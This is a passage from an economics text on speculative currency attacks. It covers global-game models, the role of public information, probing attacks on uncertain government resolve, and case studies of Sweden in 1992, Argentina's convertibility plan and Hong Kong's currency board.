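This also explains how thousands of traders can act together without a signal to start. At a strength of 0.88 nobody attacks, and at 0.78 everybody does. If the strength drifts down from 0.88 to 0.78 over a summer, the entire market goes from not attacking to attacking in that time. With errors a tenth as large, the same change happens over a tenth of the distance, perhaps in a day. In a narrow band just above the threshold, many traders attack, but too few to succeed. At 0.81, for example, 70 percent attack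 and lose.

A small error can have such a large effect because it limits what traders know about one another. A trader whose estimate is 0.6 knows that the promise isn't doomed, because the true strength is at least 0.55. She also knows that the others know this, because their estimates are at least 0.5. But each further step ("everyone knows that everyone knows") lowers the minimum by another 0.1, and by the seventh she can no longer be sure that the statement is true. The soundness of the promise is therefore never common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

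Morris and Shin therefore suggested looking for news before a crisis that people interpret differently. Rumours of political trouble in the Mexican state of Chiapas, which newspapers blamed for the 1994 crisis, might have mattered even if no investor thought they had much bearing on the peso. In the simple game, a promise with a strength of 0.6 can survive for years while its soundness is common knowledge, then fall when people become slightly unsure what others believe.

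### Self-fulfilling and predictable at once

If there is only one threshold, an exit can be both self-fulfilling and determined by fundamentals, so much of the dispute over which of the two explains 1992 is unnecessary. For example, when c is 0.2, a promise with a strength of 0.6 is certain to fall, even though it would survive if traders held back.

Morris and Shin used this to reinterpret Gary Gorton's study of American bank panics between 1863 and 1914. Gorton had asked whether panics were random and self-confirming or whether depositors ran when some measure of the banks' riskiness passed a threshold, and he found that the second explanation performed well. Morris and Shin replied that depositors may run at a threshold and still run only because they expect others to. Self-fulfilling attacks are therefore consistent with weak currencies falling more often than strong ones, as Eichengreen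 and colleagues found for the countries that changed their parities. Hélène Rey, in another comment on Morris and Shin's paper, pointed out that this pattern isn't evidence for a single threshold, because the older models also have a region where exit is certain and one where it is impossible, and so predict the same thing.

### Moving the threshold

A government can protect a promise by raising interest rates, which raises c. To raise c to 0.6 in the florin example, the central bank would have to push the interest rate to about 77 percent a year for the month. Overnight bets are harder to deter. For an overnight bet on a 10 percent fall, Britain's interest rate of 15 percent puts the threshold above 0.99, and Sweden's rate of 500 percent puts it at about 0.86. The simple game also overstates how well this defence works, because it holds the strength of the promise fixed, whereas high interest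 rates make a government more willing to abandon the promise.

A tax on currency trades also raises c, the cost of attacking as a fraction of the gain from a devaluation, by more when the expected devaluation is small. A 1 percent tax adds 0.1 to c if the expected devaluation is 10 percent, but only 0.02 if it is 50 percent. Morris and Shin likewise concluded that small taxes have the most effect when the attacks they prevent would have done little damage.

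The amount of money available to speculators matters too. If it doubles, half as many traders can break the same promise, and a promise with a strength of 1.2, which no attack could break, now has a strength of 0.6. The 1998 article wrongly claimed that speculators' wealth stops mattering as their errors approach zero. Its formula assumes that the undecided trader always thinks success and failure equally likely, but her chance of success depends on how many other traders she needs. Frank Heinemann derived a limit in 2000 that accounts for this. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) uses his version, which gives 1 − c in the simple game.

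### When everyone sees the same news

So far the traders have had only their own estimates. Now suppose there is also a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. A trader learns mainly about the promise from her private estimate, but she also learns about what the other traders are thinking from the public signal.

Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of the private ones, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Atkeson worked through a game of the same form, about a crowd deciding whether to riot. If the errors are normally distributed, his equation has a single solution whenever

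α / √β ≤ √(2π), which is about 2.5

The standard deviation of the private error must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the standard deviation of the public error. If the public error is 0.1, the private error can be at most 0.025. If the public error is halved to 0.05, the private error must fall to about 0.006. Private information must therefore be more precise than public information, by a factor that grows as public information improves.

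If the condition fails, several outcomes can again be possible. Suppose c is 0.2, an announcement puts the strength at 0.5, and both errors are 0.1. There are then three solutions. The threshold is almost 0 in one, almost 1 in another, and in between in the third, which is unstable. A promise with a strength of 0.5 survives if traders expect one another to hold back and falls if they expect an attack.

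Public news has a disproportionate effect even when there is only one threshold. With the public error still at 0.1 and the private error reduced to 0.01, the threshold is 0.76 if the announcement puts the strength at 0.9, and 0.84 if it puts it at 0.7. A promise whose true strength is 0.8 therefore survives the first announcement but not the second, although the traders' own estimates are almost exact in both cases. Morris and Shin regarded this effect as the most distinctive prediction of their theory. Schlesinger's remarks are a plausible example, since each trader who read them could assume that the others had too.

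The 1998 article recommended prominent public announcements. If doubt about what others know brings on a crisis, the authorities should restore common knowledge, as a speaker does in a town hall where each listener can see that all the others are listening. Morris and Shin thought that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the peso worked more through its publicity than through its size. The evidence can't separate the two effects, because the money also strengthened Mexico's promise. Inside the ripe region, an announcement that restores common knowledge makes the good outcome possible again but doesn't rule out the bad one.

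The condition matters when the terms of an exit are published. Suppose a promiser announces that it will leave if 60 percent of some group demand it. Everyone then knows the commitment's strength exactly, so the public signal is in effect infinitely precise, and no amount of private information can restore the single threshold. Each member knows how many must act and has only to guess whether the others will. If the published terms instead showed that no attack could succeed, they would be reassuring, because nobody would have a reason to try.

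Publishing the procedure for abandoning a commitment does not reveal how strong the commitment is. Everyone knew how a member could leave the ERM, but traders had to estimate how much the British government would endure before leaving.

Rey found some of this paradoxical, since it means that economies with more accurate public data are more likely to have several possible outcomes. She also noted that economists need the values of α and β to know whether a country has one possible outcome or several, and that these values are extremely hard to determine. It isn't even clear whether private information means inside knowledge or just differences of temperament among traders who read the same news.

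### Prices as public signals

Atkeson chose a riot as his example because rioters, unlike currency traders, don't check asset prices. He argued that if the state of the economy determines whether a peg will fall, interest rates and currency options should already reflect whether it will. Every trader could then infer the outcome from those prices and ignore her own estimate, but the argument for a single threshold depends on traders acting on different estimates.

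Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, added a financial market to the game. The price of an asset combines what all the traders know, with some noise, and so acts as a public signal. As private information improves, the price becomes more accurate too, so private information never gains the lead in accuracy that the condition requires. If the price is as accurate as one trader's estimate, the condition holds only when the typical error is at least 0.4, almost half the width of the ripe region. With smaller errors there can be several outcomes, whereas in the original argument small errors guaranteed a single one. Angeletos and Werning found that the price can then take more than one value. They reached similar results without a price, when people observe one another's actions instead.

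An interest rate acts as a signal and also sets the cost of an attack. *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski, 2005) models both roles. Each trader chooses between a domestic bond that pays a net return of r and a dollar that gains 1 if the government devalues and nothing if it doesn't. She buys the dollar if she thinks the chance of a devaluation is greater than r. The interest rate therefore takes the place of the attack cost c, and the market sets it.

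The outcome depends on why the government would abandon its commitment. Suppose it does so because of high interest rates, once the interest rate r reaches the government's strength of 0.5. If nobody expects a devaluation, r is close to 0 and the government keeps its commitment. If everybody expects one, r is close to 1 and the government abandons it. Errors in traders' private information hardly affect this result. A trader who can see the interest rate doesn't need to guess how many others are selling, because the government's decision depends only on the rate.

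If the government abandons its commitment because it has lost its reserves, the number of possible outcomes depends on the bond market. Several outcomes are possible when the supply of bonds responds strongly to the interest rate and random shocks to that supply are small, because the interest rate then reveals a good deal about the traders' information. If the supply is fixed or the shocks are large, only one outcome is possible.

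Tarashev's *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates* (2003) had already given the best reply to Atkeson. In its model, the government cares about both the interest rate and its reserves. The same interest rate can accompany a large or small outflow of reserves, so traders who all see the rate remain unsure what the others are doing. This uncertainty produces a single outcome under weaker conditions than Morris and Shin needed, but only for some parameter values. Hellwig and colleagues treat this result as a special case of theirs in which there are reserve losses and the supply of bonds is fixed.

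Britain in 1992 looks more like the case Tarashev's reply doesn't cover, because the government worried more about interest rates than about lost reserves. If Hellwig and colleagues are right, two outcomes would still have been possible for sterling even with small errors in traders' private information.

### One large trader

All these models assume that no single trader is big enough to affect the outcome. Krugman had dropped that assumption in his argument about very large traders, whom he called "Soroi".

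*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models a single large investor and many small ones in a global game, where each decides independently using private information. Even when the small investors can't see what the large one does, his presence leads them to attack when fundamentals are stronger than they would need to be without him.

Suppose that, in the simple game, a fund controls a quarter of the speculative money and knows the strength of the promise exactly. It joins the attack whenever its money will make the attack succeed, so the promise falls if the fund's quarter plus the money of the small traders who attack reaches θ. The undecided small trader still considers every share of the other small traders equally likely to attack. The threshold below which the promise falls therefore rises from 1 − c to 1 − 0.75c. With c at 0.2 it rises from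 0.8 to 0.85, and with c at 0.6 from 0.4 to 0.55. A large trader therefore matters most when attacking is expensive and small traders would otherwise be cautious.

Corsetti and colleagues report that a large investor's effect on small investors can be small or absent, depending on how precise his information is compared with theirs. The effect is much stronger if they can see him move first. In the simple game, traders who see a well-informed fund sell can infer that it expects to win, and if they all follow, any promise with a strength below 1 is abandoned. This is close to what Krugman had in mind. Soros's fund could have influenced others in both ways, but it did most of its selling before the public knew about it.

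### The game in the laboratory

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had students play the game for money. The detailed figures come from the 2002 version of their working paper and may differ slightly from the published ones.

The experiment had 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 participants who could not communicate. The instructions did not mention speculation. In each situation a participant chose between option A, which paid a fixed 20 or 50 points, and option B, the attack. B paid Y points, with Y drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. A high Y stood for a weak promise, since it raised the prize and reduced the number of attackers needed. In the harder version, B needed all 15 participants when Y was 20, ten when it was 40 and five when it was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y.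 In the other 12, each participant saw only a private number within 10 points of Y. Everyone made 160 decisions and learned the results after every ten.

Behaviour was consistent when everyone saw Y, although the theory of several outcomes implies that it should be erratic. Participants who were new to the game used a sensible cut-off rule 92 percent of the time, attacking above some value of Y and never below it. Each group soon settled on a value above which attacks succeeded.

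| Safe payoff | Attackers needed when Y is 40 | Value predicted by the global game | Average when everyone saw Y | Average with private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 20 | 6 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| 50 | 6 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |

As the theory predicts, attacks were rarer on average when the safe option paid more or when B needed more people. But the averages often differed from the predicted values, especially when the safe payoff was 50 and groups attacked far more readily than the global game predicts. The figures for the easier version come from only two groups under each condition.

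Public information made attacks slightly more frequent and no less predictable. Groups in which everyone saw Y could succeed at values about 2.5 points lower, which raises the chance of a successful attack by about three percentage points. They also made fewer mistakes once they had some practice. Heinemann and colleagues concluded that economists shouldn't take the existence of several equilibria as a sign that public information is destabilizing.

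That conclusion holds more clearly within a group than between groups. Nine inexperienced groups played the harder version with a safe payoff of 20 and full information, and the values they settled on ranged from about 33 to 48. Someone who knew the rules but had never watched a particular group could have misjudged its value by many points. The spread was much the same with private numbers, so public information didn't cause it and private errors didn't remove it. The students also had advantages that currency traders lack. They faced the same 14 people in every round, saw the results at once, and had no rumours or market prices to interpret.

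### How far people reason

The theory's single threshold seems to require traders to reason through an implausible number of steps. Experiments that Heinemann and colleagues cite found that people rarely reason more than three levels deep about what others believe. In the example with c at 0.2, three rounds establish only that promises weaker than 0.2 will fall and that those stronger than 0.95 will survive. More accurate information increases the number of rounds needed. If the traders' errors are a tenth as large, it takes more than 400 rounds to show that a promise with a strength of 0.79 will fall.

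Traders can end up near the threshold without reasoning this way. Someone with no idea what others will do might treat every share of attackers as equally likely, and this belief also leads to 1 − c. In symmetric games like the one above, it always gives the same answer as the global game. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, made the players unequal so that the two predictions differed, and the simple belief predicted individual choices better. The threshold may therefore be a fair guide to behaviour even if people don't follow the long chain of reasoning. The earlier students attacked somewhat more readily than this belief implies. When everyone saw Y, their choices fit best if each participant expected any other to attack with a probability of about two-thirds, though the researchers arrived at that figure only after seeing the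 data.

Another objection is that the game ends after one attack. Rey observed that if people could see how many had joined a run, they could infer the fundamentals from that number. If the fundamentals change slowly, public information becomes more precise with every round, and a situation that began with one possible outcome may end up with several.

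## Why uncertain resolve invites tests

Speculators who fail to break a peg can try again with more information about the government's resolve, which is how much economic harm it will accept before abandoning the peg. Before the first attack they can only estimate this, but afterwards they have seen the government accept some harm to defend the peg.

Such estimates are often badly wrong. Krugman admitted in 1996 that he had misjudged several governments, overestimating the resolve of some and underestimating that of others. Norman Lamont's speeches about defending sterling had sounded Churchillian, yet soon after the exit he said that the devaluation had him singing in the bath. Argentina kept its peso at one to the dollar through a banking crisis and unemployment above 20 percent. Krugman thought that nobody, including the government itself, could be sure what a government would endure until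 it was under attack.

### What a probing attack is

A probing attack is one that speculators make while the promiser's resolve is uncertain, and its outcome reveals whether the promiser will make the sacrifices needed to keep the commitment. Krugman pointed out that none of the speculators need be trying to find this out. Each sells because she expects to profit at the current odds, and their selling tests the promiser's resolve as a by-product.

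The speculator in the earlier example, who borrowed florins at 8 percent, stood to gain about 39 times what she could lose, so she would have sold them even if she thought the government had a 90 percent chance of keeping its commitment. If she had only wanted to find out how tough the government was, she would have done better to wait and let other traders risk their money testing it.

A government can prevent a test by making a bet against its commitment unattractive or by removing doubt about its resolve. Promising to keep the commitment does little to remove that doubt, because a government that expected to abandon it would say the same.

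### Two governments that look alike

Krugman's model of this has two types of government, which differ only in their exit cost C, and traders can't tell them apart. Let q be the chance that C is low. Suppose that C is either 0.01 or 0.04, q is 0.5, and a and b are both 1. The gap is certain to keep growing.

If traders knew the exit cost, they would attack a low-cost government at a gap of 5 percent and a high-cost government at 10 percent. Those are the points where the two crisis zones begin. Since they don't know it, they have to allow for the chance that the government will stay. The devaluation they expect is therefore only q times the gap, and a low-cost government leaves if

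((a + q × b) × g)² > 0.01

With these numbers, a low-cost government abandons the peg once the gap passes 6.7 percent, and the first attack comes at that point. Traders suddenly expect a devaluation of 3.3 percent, half the gap, and interest rates rise to match. Staying now costs (0.067 + 0.033)², or 0.01, more than twice what it would cost if the peg were trusted. A high-cost government still stays, because leaving would cost it 0.04.

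The attack therefore succeeds half the time. If the peg survives, traders know the exit cost is high. They stop expecting a devaluation, and interest rates fall. The calm lasts until the gap reaches 10 percent, when even a government with a high exit cost abandons the peg.

Krugman dated the first attack with the same backward reasoning he used for a known exit cost. The reasoning starts at a gap just below 10 percent, where a low-cost government would leave at once, and continues down to 6.7 percent.

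It goes no further, because a high-cost government would survive any earlier attack. Suppose traders panic at a gap of 6 percent and believe that exit is certain. Once they remember that the government may be high-cost, they expect a devaluation of only 3 percent. Staying then costs 0.0081, and even a low-cost government stays. But this assumes that traders correct their mistake before interest rates reflect it. Otherwise, staying would cost 0.0144 and a low-cost government would leave.

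| Chance that the exit cost is low (q) | Gap at the first attack | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gap at which a surviving peg falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 90% | 10% |

Uncertainty about a government's exit cost helps a government whose cost is low and hurts one whose cost is high. With q at 0.5, a low-cost government keeps its peg until the gap reaches 6.7 percent instead of 5 percent, because traders may think its exit cost is high. A high-cost government has to pay for a defence that it would have avoided if traders had known its exit cost. A good reputation delays the test, but the gap is larger when the test comes. If q is 0.1 and a government survives, the gap can widen by less than one more percentage point before the peg falls.

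Uncertainty doesn't always produce a separate test. If the high exit cost were 0.0225 instead of 0.04, even the tougher government would leave at a gap of 7.5 percent. With q at 0.2, the formula for a first attack gives 8.3 percent, which is above that level, so traders would make a single attack at 7.5 percent and both types would leave.

Krugman argued that a failed attack may have been a sensible bet at the time, though observers tend to call it herd behaviour. The attack on the Argentine peso after Mexico's devaluation failed, for example, but the speculators didn't know how much the Argentine government would put up with.

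### Sweden's reputation

Krugman's clearest example of a probing attack was Sweden in 1992. Traders had reason to doubt Swedish promises. *From Crises to Targeting Inflation*, the Riksbank's history of its policy, describes how the incoming finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, denied on 1 October 1982 that he intended to devalue, though he and his party's leaders had decided to do so days before. A week after his denial, Sweden devalued by 16 percent, its second devaluation in less than a year.

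According to the Library of Congress (2022), Sweden came to regret these devaluations. In October 1990 the government declared that fighting inflation took priority over all other economic goals, and said it wanted to join the European Community. But Denmark and France had each needed several years to convince traders that they had changed, and the krona's new peg dated only from May 1991. When Finland devalued that November, money left Sweden too. The Riksbank raised its interest rate from 10.5 to 17.5 percent in two steps, kept the peg, and lowered the rate again in the spring.

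### The September defence

The Riksbank defended the krona mainly through its marginal rate, the rate it charged commercial banks for borrowing overnight. The last column of this table shows the minimum probability a speculator had to assign to a 10 percent devaluation by the next day for an overnight bet against the krona to be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out interest earned on foreign currency.

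| Date in 1992 | Marginal rate | Break-even chance of a devaluation by the next day |
|---|---|---|
| End of August | 16% | 1 in 230 |
| 8 September | 24% | 1 in 150 |
| 9 September | 75% | 1 in 50 |
| 14 September | 20% | 1 in 180 |
| 16 September, morning | 75% | 1 in 50 |
| 16 September, afternoon | 500% | 1 in 7 |
| 21 September | 50% | 1 in 75 |
| 30 September | 24% | 1 in 150 |
| 10 November | 11.5% | 1 in 320 |

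The attack began in earnest on 8 September, when Finland floated its currency. At seven the next morning, the Riksbank's board agreed to raise its key interest rate to 75 percent and borrow 120 billion kronor abroad. This ended a long-standing rule against government borrowing in foreign currency. The Riksbank quickly obtained 25 billion kronor, mostly from the Bank for International Settlements, which took gold as security. *Key Swedish interest rate raised to 75%* (Marshall, 1992) quoted a government spokesman as saying of interest rates, "The sky is the limit."

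On Monday 14 September the Riksbank cut the rate to 20 percent. The Independent reported that doubts about the krona returned that week, and the yield on three-month Swedish treasury bills jumped by more than eight percentage points to 27.5 percent. Schlesinger then spoke of further pressure on currencies. On 16 September the Riksbank raised the rate back to 75 percent in the morning and, when money kept leaving, to 500 percent at 3:20 in the afternoon.

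Even an interest rate of 500 percent did not stop the outflow once sterling and the lira left the ERM that evening. Riksbank staff pointed out that a 10 percent devaluation within a day would give a speculator an annualized return of 3,650 percent. The next morning the finance minister, the bank's governor and leading board members agreed to raise the rate to 4,000 percent if necessary. At that rate, about 11 percent a day, a speculator would have lost money even if a 10 percent devaluation overnight had been certain.

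They never had to use it, because politicians supplied another kind of evidence. On 20 September the government and the opposition Social Democrats announced a joint package to reduce the budget deficit. It fell short of the cuts the Riksbank's governor, Bengt Dennis, had asked for, but the bank lowered its rate to 50 percent the next day. After a second package ten days later, the bank cut the rate to 24 percent. By 10 November the rate was 11.5 percent.

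These agreements make the September test harder to interpret. Traders had learned that the Riksbank would set an extreme interest rate for a few days, and that parties that normally opposed each other would cut spending together to save the peg. The cooperation was probably better evidence of resolve. Obstfeld shows that the bank's foreign reserves recovered during the calm. The bank also increased its contracts to deliver foreign currency later, which he suggests may have been another way to signal resolve.

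### The November attack

Some investors used the calm to prepare to leave. At the end of September the investment company Luxonen told the Riksbank's deputy governor that it would close its positions in kronor as soon as the market settled down. On 12 November it repaid foreign loans worth 15 billion kronor, which meant selling a large amount of kronor for foreign currency. The same day the National Debt Office, which borrows for the Swedish government, failed to sell all the treasury bills it was offering. The next day 32 billion kronor left the country.

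The Riksbank raised interest rates only modestly this time, rather than repeating its September defence, and relied on its reserves. In six days it sold over 160 billion kronor's worth, more than it had planned to borrow in September. It sterilized most of these sales, so interest rates rose less than they otherwise would have. On 19 November it let the krona float.

When Sweden's peg ended, the Riksbank's foreign reserves and its contracts for later delivery added up to about zero. That resembles the 1979 model, in which reserves run out, but Obstfeld explains that the resemblance is an artefact of how the Swedish state kept its books. The National Debt Office had borrowed foreign currency on the Riksbank's behalf, so the state's net reserves were arguably already negative, and it could still have tried to borrow more.

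Krugman's two-type model explains the September attack on Sweden better than the November one. In the model, a government that survives the first attack has a high exit cost, and a second attack succeeds only after the gap has grown considerably. With q at 0.5, the gap would have had to widen from 6.7 to 10 percent during the roughly seven weeks of calm between the attacks, which is hard to believe of an economy whose wages and prices change slowly.

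The government's resolve more likely changed. A fall in the exit cost can make a safe peg vulnerable even if the gap stays the same. At a gap of 7 percent, a fall from 0.04 to a little under 0.02 would be enough. Britain's and Italy's exits had made leaving less embarrassing. Defending the peg may also have changed how much the government was willing to bear.

### What traders learn when a promise survives

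Whether surviving an attack makes a promise safer depends on how much the attack reveals about the promise's strength and how much of that strength it uses up. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) studies only the first effect. In its model, the global game of the previous section continues for as long as the promise stands. In each period, every trader gets new private information about the promise's strength, which never changes, and decides whether to attack.

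The first attack works as it does in the single-period game, and it succeeds only if the promise's strength is below some threshold. If the promise survives, everyone knows that it is stronger than that threshold and that the others know this too. From then on, no trader is pessimistic enough to attack regardless of what the others do. In the simple game with an attack cost c of 0.2, a surviving promise must be stronger than 0.8. An undecided trader would then think a second attack had less than a 0.2 chance of succeeding, so she would not join one. The promise is safe as long as its strength and the cost of attacking stay the same.

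That example leaves out any view of the promise that traders shared before the first attack. Angeletos and colleagues found that if traders began with a high opinion of the promise and their private information keeps improving, further attacks become possible, and their number and timing can vary. Without new information, there is no second attack. A good reputation restrains traders whose own estimates of the promise are low, but they rely on the reputation less as those estimates become more accurate.

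Calm periods, when no attack is possible, alternate with periods when one is possible but not certain. The more aggressive the first attack, the more traders learn from its failure, and the more new information they need before they can attack again. The strength of the promise may determine whether it is eventually abandoned, but not when or after how many attacks. A small piece of news can end even a long calm, so a long calm does not show that the danger has passed.

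*Coordination and Social Learning*, a paper on a similar repeated game, adds that players overreact to public information because each cares what the others will do. The paper is about what players learn from one another, and the outcome of a currency attack is information of this kind, so traders may overreact to a failed attack as well as to a successful one.

Denmark fits the optimistic view. Its government announced a fixed-rate policy in September 1982 and did not devalue when Sweden did the next month. According to the Riksbank, this commitment and later reforms won Denmark credibility, and it came through the crisis of 1992 and 1993 without the kind of exit Sweden made. But that took ten years, and the reforms make it hard to say how much the early refusal to devalue contributed.

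Traders also learned less from the Swedish test than its severity suggests. In the simple game, surviving an overnight rate of 500 percent shows only that a promise is stronger than about 0.86. At 11.5 percent, an overnight attack brings down any promise weaker than about 0.997. A promise with a strength of 0.9 would therefore survive at 500 percent but become vulnerable again once the central bank cut the rate. Lower rates also make the promise stronger, because they hurt the economy less, so the danger was smaller than these figures imply. Still, traders in November had not seen how the peg would fare under attack at ordinary interest rates.

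### What a defence uses up

Allan Drazen and Paul Masson made the opposite argument in 1994. A government that defends its currency shows that it is tough, but the high interest rates this requires also raise unemployment. Because unemployment persists, the government then has a stronger reason to abandon the commitment. Defending the currency can therefore make the government's promise less credible later, even if nobody doubts its sincerity.

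The two-type example shows when this happens. With q at 0.1, the first attack comes at a gap of 9.1 percent. Nine governments in ten survive it and prove that their exit cost is high. But if the defence adds one percentage point to the gap, it rises to 10.1 percent, where even a high-cost government leaves if traders expect it to. Every survivor can then be forced out, whereas only one government in ten could have been before the attack. With q at 0.5, the same damage takes the gap from 6.7 to 7.7 percent, still well below the level at which a high-cost government can be forced out. A test this early can leave the promise more secure.

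Obstfeld explains why Sweden gave up its peg in much the same way. He writes that economic pain accumulates, and that the government had taken all it could in September and was unwilling to take much more. The Riksbank's history describes some of that pain. Interest rates after inflation rose from 1 or 2 percent in 1991 to more than 10 percent at times in 1992. Foreign lenders became reluctant to deal with Swedish banks, so the Riksbank transferred part of its own foreign currency to them, up to 57 billion kronor at the peak. It also opened a credit line of 18 billion kronor for mortgage lenders. The finance ministry hired a headhunter to find directors for banks that the state might have to take over.

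Politicians saw the problem while they were still defending the peg. On the night of the second package, the Social Democratic leader, Ingvar Carlsson, asked Dennis twice whether they would have wasted their ammunition if the defence failed. Each package had required parties to accept cuts that their voters disliked, and a further defence might have required more cuts.

The evidence from the calm is mixed. Interest rates fell and reserves rose, and one minister recalled hoping that devaluation rumours had ended for good. But the Riksbank's *1992*, a short official account, says that unease about the krona never abated and that confidence had largely run out. Both may be true, since traders could believe that the government had meant what it said in September and still doubt that it could defend the krona a second time. Sweden's exit in November supports this reading, but exhaustion and the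 British and Italian exits were both at work by the end of September, so their effects can't be separated.

### When a defence looks like weakness

Traders can also infer from a visible defence that the government is worried. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan examined this in an earlier article (2006), where a policymaker knows how strong its position is and can raise the cost of attacking before traders move.

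A very strong government doesn't need to defend its commitment, and a very weak one would fail if it tried, so only governments between these extremes have a reason to raise interest rates. Traders can therefore infer from a rise in rates that the commitment is worth defending but in some danger. This raises their confidence if they had thought the commitment hopeless, and lowers it if they had thought it perfectly safe.

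How traders interpret a defence also depends on what they expected to see. The government gains nothing by raising the rate to 24 percent if traders would ignore the rise. If they will hold back only when the rate reaches 75 percent, every government that hopes to keep its peg has to go that far. In the 2006 model, many such thresholds are consistent with rational behaviour, and the government can't choose among them. Because its actions reveal information, they bring back some of the multiple outcomes that private errors had removed.

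Contemporaries disagreed about what the Swedish rates meant. The Riksbank's history cites The Times, which doubted that the peg could last and saw ridiculously high interest rates as usually the last resort of a country about to give in. The paper said the Bank of France had held a rate of 1,000 percent for weeks in March 1983 before it gave up. The trader at Morgan Stanley also took Britain's 15 percent rate as a sign that the country was about to give in. Yet extreme rates helped Sweden keep its peg in September, at least for a time, so they don't always convince traders that a peg is about to fall.

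Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because traders draw conclusions from inaction too. On 16 September they took the Bank of England's silence at 9:45 as hesitation and kept selling. In November the Riksbank raised rates modestly. Traders had seen it charge 500 percent two months earlier, so they had reason to take the smaller increases as a sign that it would not do so again.

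## Raising the cost of exit, removing it, or backing the promise without limit

Sweden's extreme interest rates saved its peg for only two months. For longer protection, a government can strengthen its promise before speculators attack. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) discusses several ways to do this. A government can make the peg harder to abandon by staking its prestige on it or signing treaties. It can also give up its own currency, which leaves speculators nothing to sell, or stop defending a particular rate, so that they have no fixed price to sell at. Some central banks have also promised to buy without limit.

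### Argentina's convertibility law

In 1991, after two years of hyperinflation, Argentina's Convertibility Plan fixed the peso by law at one to the dollar, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Role of the IMF in Argentina, 1991-2002*. The plan created something close to a currency board, in which the central bank issues domestic money only in exchange for foreign reserves. A dollar of reserves backed each peso in the monetary base (cash plus the commercial banks' deposits at the central bank).

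The central bank held a dollar for every peso it had issued, so it could buy them all back. This ruled out the crisis in the 1979 model, but it did not protect the commercial banks. Suppose they held 10 billion pesos in cash and reserves against 50 billion in deposits. Depositors trying to withdraw 20 billion could force the banks to close, even though the central bank still had a dollar for every peso it had issued.

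After Mexico devalued in December 1994, speculators also sold the Argentine peso, although the two countries traded very little. Krugman and colleagues presume that speculators suspected Argentina's government might abandon the currency board to reduce unemployment. As people exchanged pesos for dollars, the monetary base shrank quickly, which caused a banking crisis and a severe recession. Foreign official loans propped up the banks, the government kept the peg, and growth returned in 1996.

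The IMF at first doubted that the peg would last, but its Independent Evaluation Office reports that the Fund became much more optimistic, in private as well as in public, after Argentina came through the Mexican crisis. The peg's survival was good evidence that the government would accept a bank run and high unemployment in 1995, but little evidence of how the peg would hold up if the gap became much larger, as it did after Brazil devalued in 1999 while Argentina was already in recession.

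By then the law had made leaving far more expensive. Argentines trusted it enough to borrow in dollars while earning pesos. A shopkeeper who owed $10,000 needed 10,000 pesos to repay it under the peg, but would need 30,000 if the peso fell to three to the dollar. The exit-cost model treats C as a fixed sum, whereas the harm from dollar debts grows with the size of the devaluation. A simple way to include this is to write

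C = 0.01 + k × g

where k measures how much people owe in dollars. If a and b are both 1, as in the earlier examples, the results are as follows.

| Dollar debts (k) | Crisis zone | Government's loss if it leaves at the top of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 10% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 6.4% to 16.2% | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 8.1% to 24.1% | 0.058 |

With k at 0.2, a trusted government keeps its peg until the gap reaches 24 percent instead of 10 percent. When it leaves, it loses almost six times as much, and it has also endured a growing gap for longer. The lower end of the zone moves much less than the upper end, so dollar debts do more to keep a government in a peg that no longer suits it than to protect the peg from panic.

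Argentina's exit fits this pattern. In December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals from banks, and the president resigned amid riots. His successors defaulted on part of the public debt and ended convertibility in January 2002. By the middle of the year a dollar cost more than 3.5 pesos, and output fell about 11 percent over 2002.

The government then let people repay their dollar loans from Argentine banks at one peso to the dollar, but converted dollar deposits at 1.4 pesos to the dollar. This shifted much of the loss from borrowers to depositors, banks and taxpayers. Lenders and depositors who had counted on dollar contracts to bind the government found that it could rewrite those contracts too.

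The IMF evaluation argues that the Fund should have helped Argentina leave its currency peg sooner. It accepts that exit was already very costly and that the Fund's support was justified at first, but the Fund increased its lending twice and kept supporting the peg through 2001, despite repeated policy failures. Some of that money could have softened the exit. This mistake is easy to make when exit is costly, because each further loan looks cheap compared with a collapse, and the cost of a collapse rises while the lending continues.

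How much a government loses by leaving also depends on what its exit leads people to believe. Krugman and colleagues compare Britain with Mexico, where the first devaluation was only 15 percent, but the peso soon fell to half its previous value and output fell by 7 percent the next year. They tentatively suggest that investors lost faith in the British chancellor but still trusted British institutions, whereas in Mexico they began to doubt that reformers were in charge. A government that presents its peg as proof of all its other promises risks the credibility of those promises if it abandons the peg.

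### Hong Kong's currency board

Hong Kong has pegged its dollar to the US dollar since 1983, also through a currency board. Krugman and colleagues wrote in 1997 that after a brief test the markets seemed to have decided the Hong Kong dollar was safe. But a new attack that October briefly pushed the overnight interest rate between banks to about 280 percent, and speculators returned in August 1998.

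The 1998 attack on the Hong Kong dollar exploited the way a currency board works. When people sell Hong Kong dollars to the authorities, the monetary base shrinks and interest rates rise automatically. Speculators therefore sold the currency and bet on a fall in Hong Kong share prices. They would profit on the currency if the peg broke, and on the shares if it held, because the high interest rates defending it would push share prices down.

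The government responded by buying about HK$118 billion of shares in two weeks, which took away the profit on the second bet. In September it made it easier for banks to borrow overnight against government paper, so that a given amount of selling would raise interest rates less. In the exit-cost model, this change lowered b, the harm done by an expected devaluation. It also lowered the cost of selling the currency short.

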